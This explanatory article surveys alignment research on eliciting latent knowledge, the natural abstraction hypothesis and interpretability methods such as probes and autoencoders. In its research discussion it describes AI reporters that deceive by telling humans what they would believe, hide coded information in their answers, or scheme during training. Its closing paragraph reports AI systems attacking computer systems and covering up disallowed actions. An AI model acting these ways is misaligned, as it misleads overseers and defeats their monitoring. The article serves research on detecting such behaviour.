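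Leaving out the edge cases may be safe if AI systems can keep people alive and well in ways that nobody would dispute. People could then leave the harder questions to their future selves. A plan that makes it unclear whether anyone is still alive has already gone wrong, so the AI doesn't need to classify the result. Questions about causes can also replace difficult questions about definitions. If an AI assembles what looks like a strawberry from atoms, it may be unclear whether the result is a strawberry, but it is much clearer that it didn't grow on a plant descended from those that existed before the AI.

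In the familiar example of a mismatch, the AI thinks at a smaller scale than humans do. Humans think about solid objects and the AI thinks about atoms, or humans use today's particle physics and the AI uses strings. ARC finds this picture useful but thinks the problem is unlikely to arise this way. An AI might instead use higher-level concepts than ours and predict the course of a society from principles that never mention individual people. ARC worries most about a "messy" mismatch, where the AI's way of thinking is neither finer nor coarser than ours and may not consist of anything people would recognize as concepts. The AI might mix beliefs with rules of thumb about how to think, or rely on a tangle of correlations with no levels at all. ARC points to language models, whose internal workings people could only partly recognize in 2021. It also thought it possible that such models mostly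 use human concepts, so it was worried that training could produce a messy mismatch but did not claim to have found one.

### Penalties and their counterexamples

Soon after the report, ARC announced a contest in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, where it said it suspected that better data alone could not solve the problem. A training method can also penalize features of the reporter itself. If both reporters answer every training question correctly, training should select the one with the smaller penalty, so the builder needs to find a penalty that is always smaller for the direct translator.

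A complexity penalty favors the direct translator only while its translation of the predictor's concepts is simpler than the human simulator's model of human beliefs. The human model has a fixed size, but the predictor can keep growing. Suppose the question is how many people are in the room. The translation is short if the predictor represents solid bodies, and longer if it represents molecules, atoms or fields. At some point the translation becomes more complex than the entire human model, and the penalty favors the simulator.

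A limit on computation time is meant to exploit a different advantage of the direct translator, which can look up what the predictor has already worked out, while the human simulator has to reason from the video. But the lookup may itself be slow if it depends on a large share of a net with, say, 10 trillion nodes, and the human simulator may be faster if the training questions don't require much reasoning. Harder questions don't necessarily help, because something like an encrypted message could be too hard for both reporters. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample weaker than the others, because someone might still devise questions that are hard for the simulator and easy for the translator.

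The third penalty applies to reporters that use "downstream" variables, which the predictor computes late. The predicted video comes last, and an honest reporter shouldn't need it. If a robber takes the diamond behind a fake screen and the screen rips an hour later, the direct translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has predicted it. The human simulator has to wait until the predictor has also predicted the rip, because its answer depends on whether a human would notice the theft.

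ARC's report defeats this penalty by reversing the order of events. A robber first makes the camera permanently show a diamond and only then decides whether to steal the real one. The predictor can therefore determine what people will believe before it can determine what is true. A reporter under pressure to answer early does best if it says the diamond is safe as soon as it can show either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. It would then say the diamond is safe before the theft had taken place.

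Two further ideas work somewhat better. The first is to penalize reporters that work with many predictors, since a human simulator works with any predictor that outputs video, while a direct translator fits only one. A dishonest reporter can evade this penalty by checking that it is attached to the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers if it isn't. The check is easy if the predictor has a short description, as a huge simulation with simple physical laws does. The second idea is to penalize answers that are inconsistent across similar situations, but a reporter might learn to keep its false story consistent. ARC thought that some consistency test might still make honesty the easiest policy. By the end of its analysis, ARC was no longer sure that the problem had a fundamental difficulty rather than many technical ones.

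### Whether a safe identifier must know human values

A response to the report casts doubt on whether a safe automatic method can exist if it learns only from narrow data. Suppose an identifier learns from a set of cases that humans can label perfectly. It must be conservative, meaning it never answers yes when the truth is no, and helpful, meaning it answers yes to at least one case outside that set.

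Every new yes is then certain to be correct. The programmers can add it to the training data, train a new predictor and repeat the process. As long as they can keep finding suitable predictors, the process can continue until it has answered every case, but this doesn't prove that it ever will. A critic pointed out that an identifier that classifies essays could improve forever by accepting essays with one more blank space at the end each time.

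Finding human concepts in an AI's world model also seems to require knowledge of human values. If a surgical robot turned a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules, the dog's organs would look healthy, but it would starve because its body couldn't use any food on Earth. Nobody would mind if the robot did the same to a diamond. Trainers who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would not have labeled such cases. To treat the two differently, an identifier seems to need to know what people value in dogs and diamonds, although its training data contains only answers to factual questions. An identifier that stops before it reaches unfamiliar cases seems to need the same knowledge, because it has to know which changes would matter to people.

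One reply is that the identifier can label a case ambiguous. If a plan grinds the diamond to dust, the identifier can apply that label, and the planner can search for a plan that leaves the diamond clearly safe. Nobody then has to decide in advance what every arrangement of atoms counts as. Another commenter noticed that the argument starts with questions that have clear answers and later includes ones that don't, which makes it much harder to believe that suitable predictors will always be available.

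These replies protect ARC's narrow goal from the argument as it stands, and the argument's proponents concede that they have no formal proof of impossibility. The mirror-image dog is still a harder case than the ground-up diamond. Anyone can see that the dust is a doubtful case, but the trainers would look at the dog and confidently call it healthy, so an identifier that declines to answer has to notice a problem they would miss.

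### The forecasts and what followed

Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either toward a solution or toward a clear sense of why the problem is hard. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution is possible, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change the overall picture.

In early 2022, ARC invited outsiders to submit proposals. According to *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals, awarded 32 prizes and 24 honorable mentions, and paid out $274,000. A proposal could win if it handled the counterexamples ARC had already published, even if ARC then found a new one. Most submissions explored approaches that ARC had already considered.

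A popular idea was to reward a reporter whose answers help another AI. In *ELK contest submission*, Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar proposed making the predictor work from the reporter's output, reasoning that a human simulator would lose more of the information needed for good predictions. ARC's general objection to such proposals is that a reporter could hide a code in its answers, for instance by making up details that people can't check and using them to pass on information.

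Other entrants suggested training a series of reporters for gradually more capable predictors, so that each reporter needs only a small change from the last. This resembles a common hope among machine learning researchers that a system that learns honesty early will stay honest. ARC replied that a predictor might develop an entirely new way of predicting the world alongside its old one. The reporter would then need a new translation for the new method, and adding a human simulator could be simpler than learning that translation.

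By November 2022 ARC had changed its approach. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes looking for the reason the diamond appears on camera, without first translating the whole model. In trustworthy training examples, the image stays the same because light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps in a fake between two frames, the image stays the same only because someone built the fake to match. A detector that had an explanation of the normal case could detect that it no longer applied, even if the copy were perfect down to the last atom. It might also flag the mirror-image dog, whose healthy appearance would have an unusual cause.

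ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* works through a simple version of this approach. The game of life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, and a glider is a pattern that travels across it. ARC also proposed a related test in which two sensors normally fire 200 steps apart because one glider passes both. The detector has to identify when two separate gliders produce the same signals by coincidence.

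The approach needs a definition of "explanation", which ARC did not yet have at the end of 2022. It also needs a way to find explanations in real networks, and ARC thought this might well be impossible.

ARC's work has since moved further from the SmartVault. ARC later described it as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability, which reverse-engineers neural networks, with formal verification, which proves that programs behave as specified. By December 2025, according to a visitor's account in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, ARC had organized its research around the "matching sampling principle". Researchers usually estimate how often a network does something by running it on many sample inputs. According to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, ARC now wants to make such estimates by reasoning about the network instead, at least as accurately as sampling does. ARC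 reports fairly general methods for some mathematical problems of this kind, and in 2026 it launched a public contest to improve its estimates for simple networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing about the world, so success with them is still far from finding the concept of a diamond in a trained model.

Finding explanations for trained networks brings other difficulties. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* discusses a model that schemes, meaning that it behaves well in training while secretly pursuing another goal. The search would have to explain the scheming, which doesn't help the model's performance, without also explaining the many other details that don't help it. In a 2026 comment on the piece, a researcher who had returned to ARC wrote that ARC had much clearer answers to most such questions than in 2025.

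Christiano also returned, as executive director. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he says that everything a neural network does very likely has a good explanation, but he gives less than a 50% chance that finding such explanations is tractable. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The 10% is not an update to his 50% estimate from 2021, which was the chance that a solution to a different problem exists, regardless of who finds it or when. He still expects explanations to help researchers define training objectives in terms of what *causes* an observation, which is what the SmartVault's owners would need. But ARC has spent little time on that step recently, because he thinks the main bottleneck is probably finding explanations at all.

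## Whether learned world models contain human concepts

ARC looked for a method that would work however an AI represents the world. Finding diamonds or people in a world model would be easier if capable learners tended to represent the world much as humans do. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued that they do, a claim known as the natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction here is a summary that throws away most of a system's detail and keeps what is useful for prediction.

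The hypothesis makes three claims, each of which could be false on its own. The first is that the world can be summarized well. For example, a gear's temperature and rotation speed predict most of its effects without any record of its individual atoms. The second is that human concepts are summaries like this. The third is that other learners, including neural networks, arrive at the same ones.

The argument for convergence is that different learners need to predict similar things. A mouse fleeing a cat gains nothing from tracking each of the cat's hairs, because their effects fade before they reach the mouse. The cat's position and direction matter to the mouse and to anything else that has to predict the cat. But *Natural Abstractions* points out that needing to predict similar things isn't enough to give learners the same concepts. One learner might track a gear's temperature and speed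 separately, while another tracks some weighted mixture of the two. The paper reviewed Wentworth's work and found no theorem that ruled this out or showed that learners converge at all.

### When a translation must exist

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a narrower result about when a latent variable in one agent's world model is guaranteed to be a function of the latent variables in another's. In the ontology identification problem, one agent is a human and the other an AI. Both predict the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them differently.

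Consider a container of gas that has settled to a single temperature, and let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two well-separated chunks of it. Temperature has two properties here, at least to a close approximation:

- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given the temperature. Someone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about one chunk by examining the other.
- **Redundancy:** Each chunk is enough to determine the temperature by itself.

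A latent variable with both properties is a natural latent. The central theorem is that any mediator determines every redundant latent. To see why, suppose some other mediator left open whether the gas was at 20 or 30 degrees. The chunks are independent given that mediator, so one would sometimes indicate 20 degrees while the other indicated 30. But redundancy requires the chunks to indicate the same temperature every time, so the mediator must determine the temperature.

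If a human concept is a natural latent over two parts of the world, then it is a function of any set of latent variables in the AI's model that mediates between those parts.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents have this guarantee. An AI could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as its latent variable, since each trivially mediates between the two. A concept that translates into every permitted model must therefore be computable from either part alone.

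Few real concepts meet these conditions exactly, but small violations cause only small errors in the translation. Wentworth and Lorell's example is a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000 and notes each batch's median, which is the side that came up more often. The bias is an exact mediator because the two batches are independent given the bias. The median is almost redundant because both batches have the same median unless the bias is very close to one half.

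The redundancy error is the uncertainty about the first batch's median that remains, on average, for someone who has seen only the second batch. It comes to 0.058 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. A rough calculation gives nearly the same figure. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, the bias lies that close to one half about 6% of the time, and only then is the median close to a toss-up. The theorem then gives

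H(median | bias) ≤ mediation error + 2 × redundancy error = 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

where H is the uncertainty about the median that remains once the bias is known. An AI whose model contains the bias therefore has almost everything it needs to compute the median. The median does not determine the bias, since coins with biases of 0.6 and 0.9 will almost always have the same median.

### What the theorem assumes

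The human and the AI must make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may disagree about everything else. This condition is hard to meet when people consult the AI because its predictions are better than theirs.

In ARC's vault example, let X₁ and X₂ be the views from two cameras. As long as nobody tampers with the cameras, either view reveals whether the diamond is there, so the diamond's presence is redundant. If a robber can fool both cameras, neither view reveals this. The views still share the *appearance* of a diamond, which is roughly what a human simulator would report. An average error in bits can also be small even when the translation fails in rare but important cases. If a theft happens once in 10,000 cases and makes the translation a coin toss, it adds only 0.0001 bits to the average error.

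The two agents must also divide the world into the same parts. Erik and colleagues had already objected that definitions of this kind depend on the choice of variables. In their example, two particles are either both at positive positions or both at negative ones, so each particle's position carries information about the other's. A physicist could equally well describe the pair by its center of mass and the distance between the particles, and those two variables share no information. Wentworth and Lorell explicitly assume that the agents agree on the parts, which leaves open how a human and an AI would come to agree.

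There may also be no natural latent to find. An exact one exists only if the two parts are independent given some quantity that each part determines on its own. Wentworth and Lorell expect the temperature of a gas and the bias of a die to be approximate natural latents, but they don't show that "person" or "healthy" is one.

Even where every assumption holds, the theorem proves that a translation exists without giving a way to find it. Erik and colleagues illustrate the gap with functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, even though the output contains all the information in the input. Similarly, an AI's latent variables could determine a human concept that nobody could practically work out from them. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

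They also suggest why learners might use natural latents. A natural latent contains no more information than any other mediator, so a system with limited capacity should tend to rely on it. This argument is informal, and whether real networks behave this way is an empirical question.

### Evidence that learners converge

Wentworth and Lorell think convergence is largely the default. They argue that babies must already have most of the concepts that words could refer to, because they learn new words from a handful of examples. For neural networks, they cite the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed in 2024. Huh and colleagues had found that models' internal representations grow more similar as the models become more capable, even between image models and text models. They suggested that the models were approaching a shared statistical model of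 reality.

Some of that similarity came from the way researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that common similarity scores rise with a network's width even when two networks have nothing in common. Deeper networks also score higher, because researchers compare every pair of layers and report the best match. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling the data so that images no longer matched their texts, recomputing the scores each time, and counting only similarity above chance level.

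They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching texts. One standard score compares the overall pattern of similarities among all the items. Its correlation with the language models' capability was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 afterward. Another score counts how many of each item's ten nearest neighbors the two models share. Its correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on local neighborhoods, or "who is near whom", but not on a common global structure. The MIT researchers responded constructively, according to *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), an article from EPFL, the Swiss university where the team worked.

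*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes part of this conclusion. The local score depends only on *which* items are close together, while the global scores also depend on distances or similarities. The paper therefore introduces a global score that ignores distance. For each model, it finds the shortest network of links that connects all the items, then counts the links that two models share. This overlap also generally increased with capability after the correction. When the distances had to match as well, convergence weakened both locally and globally.

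More capable models therefore increasingly represent the same things as related, but they differ much more in how closely related they represent those things to be. This is evidence for convergence, but ontology identification needs much more. A designer needs to find the boundary between a diamond and a convincing fake, and the two might be neighbors in every model.

Accurate predictions don't guarantee that a model has learned the expected concepts either. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary orbits. It predicted positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further on a small number of examples of the force on each planet, reasoning that a model that already used Newton's laws would learn force easily. Its force predictions were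 poor. They searched for a formula that described these predictions and got a different nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems.

They found something similar with the board game Othello. A network trained to predict moves often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but the legal moves on its incorrect board were the same as on the real one. The network had kept the distinctions it needed for its training task and lost others that a human player would consider basic.

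In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the orbit failure to choices in the model's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins without giving the network any information about which bins were adjacent. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training. A network given a long stretch of the orbit then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When they restricted it to the most recent positions, it learned to represent forces, as Newton did. Both are human ontologies, and the number of past positions available to the network determined which one it learned.

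This fits a more cautious position from 2026, which compares concepts to the products of convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes because both have to swim fast, but octopuses live in the same sea and look nothing like them. Similarly, learners may converge on a concept only while they share data, goals and certain features of their design. An image classifier can recognize apples as reliably as people do, but label an apple a toaster after a change to the image that people barely notice. On this view, human and AI concepts might match on ordinary cases but differ when an AI searches hard for whatever best satisfies a concept, as a diamond maximizer would.

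The cautious position explains the orbit experiments better than a strong natural abstraction hypothesis does. If it is right, researchers may still find human concepts in world models, but they have to check each model for them.

### Supervised probes

The simplest way to check is to train a probe. Researchers choose a concept, collect inputs they can label, and record the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing each input. They fit a simple function, usually a linear one, that predicts the label from the activations. Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to look for spatial coordinates in the model that Vafa and colleagues had trained. The probe achieved an R² of about 0.86, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The model had learned a rough map of space, but the positions the probe predicted for a circular orbit formed a fuzzy cloud.

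In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen, Nora Belrose and colleagues ran an early test of whether probes could serve as ARC's direct translator. They trained "quirky" language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained probes on prompts the models answered truthfully and tested them on prompts containing "Bob". A probe that had learned to predict the model's output would repeat its errors on those prompts, so correct answers would be evidence that the probe had found the model's knowledge instead.

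The probes' outputs usually matched the truth. On a standard measure of how well a score separates true statements from false ones, the best method recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful prompts, and 75% on questions harder than those in its training data. The results are encouraging, but the researchers had created the errors in models that could already answer the questions correctly. They could also label every case, which the owners of the SmartVault cannot do.

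A 2025 follow-up by David Johnston, Arkajyoti Chakraborty and Belrose tested ARC's later idea of detecting anomalies. They trained detectors on the normal activations of quirky models and checked whether the detectors flagged the untruthful cases. The detectors did well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks.

Vafa and colleagues point out that if several descriptions of the world can be decoded from the same activations, a successful probe can't show which one the network uses. In Othello, probes give different results depending on whether researchers label pieces by color or by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is. Researchers also need to have the right concept already and label enough examples of it to train a probe, so probes can't discover a concept nobody thought to look for.

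### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network, trained without labels, that learns a large dictionary of "features" and reconstructs each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and try to work out what it represents.

Anthropic used such features to investigate an odd answer from its model Claude Opus 4.6. Researchers asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the problem, and a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's output. The researchers estimated how much each feature contributed to the answer and found that the model had worked out 491 before seeing the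 tool's output and relied on its own result more than on the tool's.

This explains one answer well, but it depends on the dictionary having the right entries. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), who report the case in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, note that these dictionaries have unpredictable gaps and that features can be hard to interpret. The method assumes that a network's state is a sum of separate parts and that people can recognize what each part means. The tangle of correlations that worried ARC would violate both assumptions.

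*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which members of a Google DeepMind team published in December 2025, describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering toward directly solving practical safety problems. Work on the method continues, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* included a new variant in June 2026.

### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder, which replaces the dictionary with ordinary language. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. One receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a more accurate reconstruction.

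The researchers first train both models on summaries of text, because otherwise the descriptions are nonsense. After this step the reconstructions typically account for 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations, rising to 60% to 80% after full training.

A description could achieve this by carrying a hidden code. ARC had feared the same trick from reporters whose answers help another AI. To check for it, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the information seems to lie mostly in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

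The researchers also tested whether the descriptions captured something the model uses. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a rhyming couplet, the description of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

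In another case, an early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as probably a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data. Someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

The main known failure is that the descriptions contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and so are claims that recur at several points in a text. The rate of false claims barely fell during training. Researchers can catch errors about the input by reading it, but they have no similar check on descriptions of what the model believes, which are the descriptions the SmartVault's owners would need.

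The method assumes that human language can express what the activation contains. If a model used a concept that people lack, the description might substitute the nearest human concept, and the lost information would show up only within the 20% to 40% of variation that the reconstruction misses. A description could also sound right because it matches what a human reader would infer from the same text, as a human simulator's answers would.

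One of Anthropic's tests resembles the quirky experiments on a larger scale. An AI agent had to find out why a model behaved as it did after researchers had deliberately misaligned it. Agents with access to the descriptions found the root cause more often than agents using other methods, and could succeed without seeing the training data responsible for the behavior.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus from fully explaining how networks work to research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve and deploy methods that inspect activations directly. Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems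 have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. Anthropic had already used natural language autoencoders to diagnose unwanted behavior when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise skepticism about any single factual claim in the descriptions these autoencoders produce.
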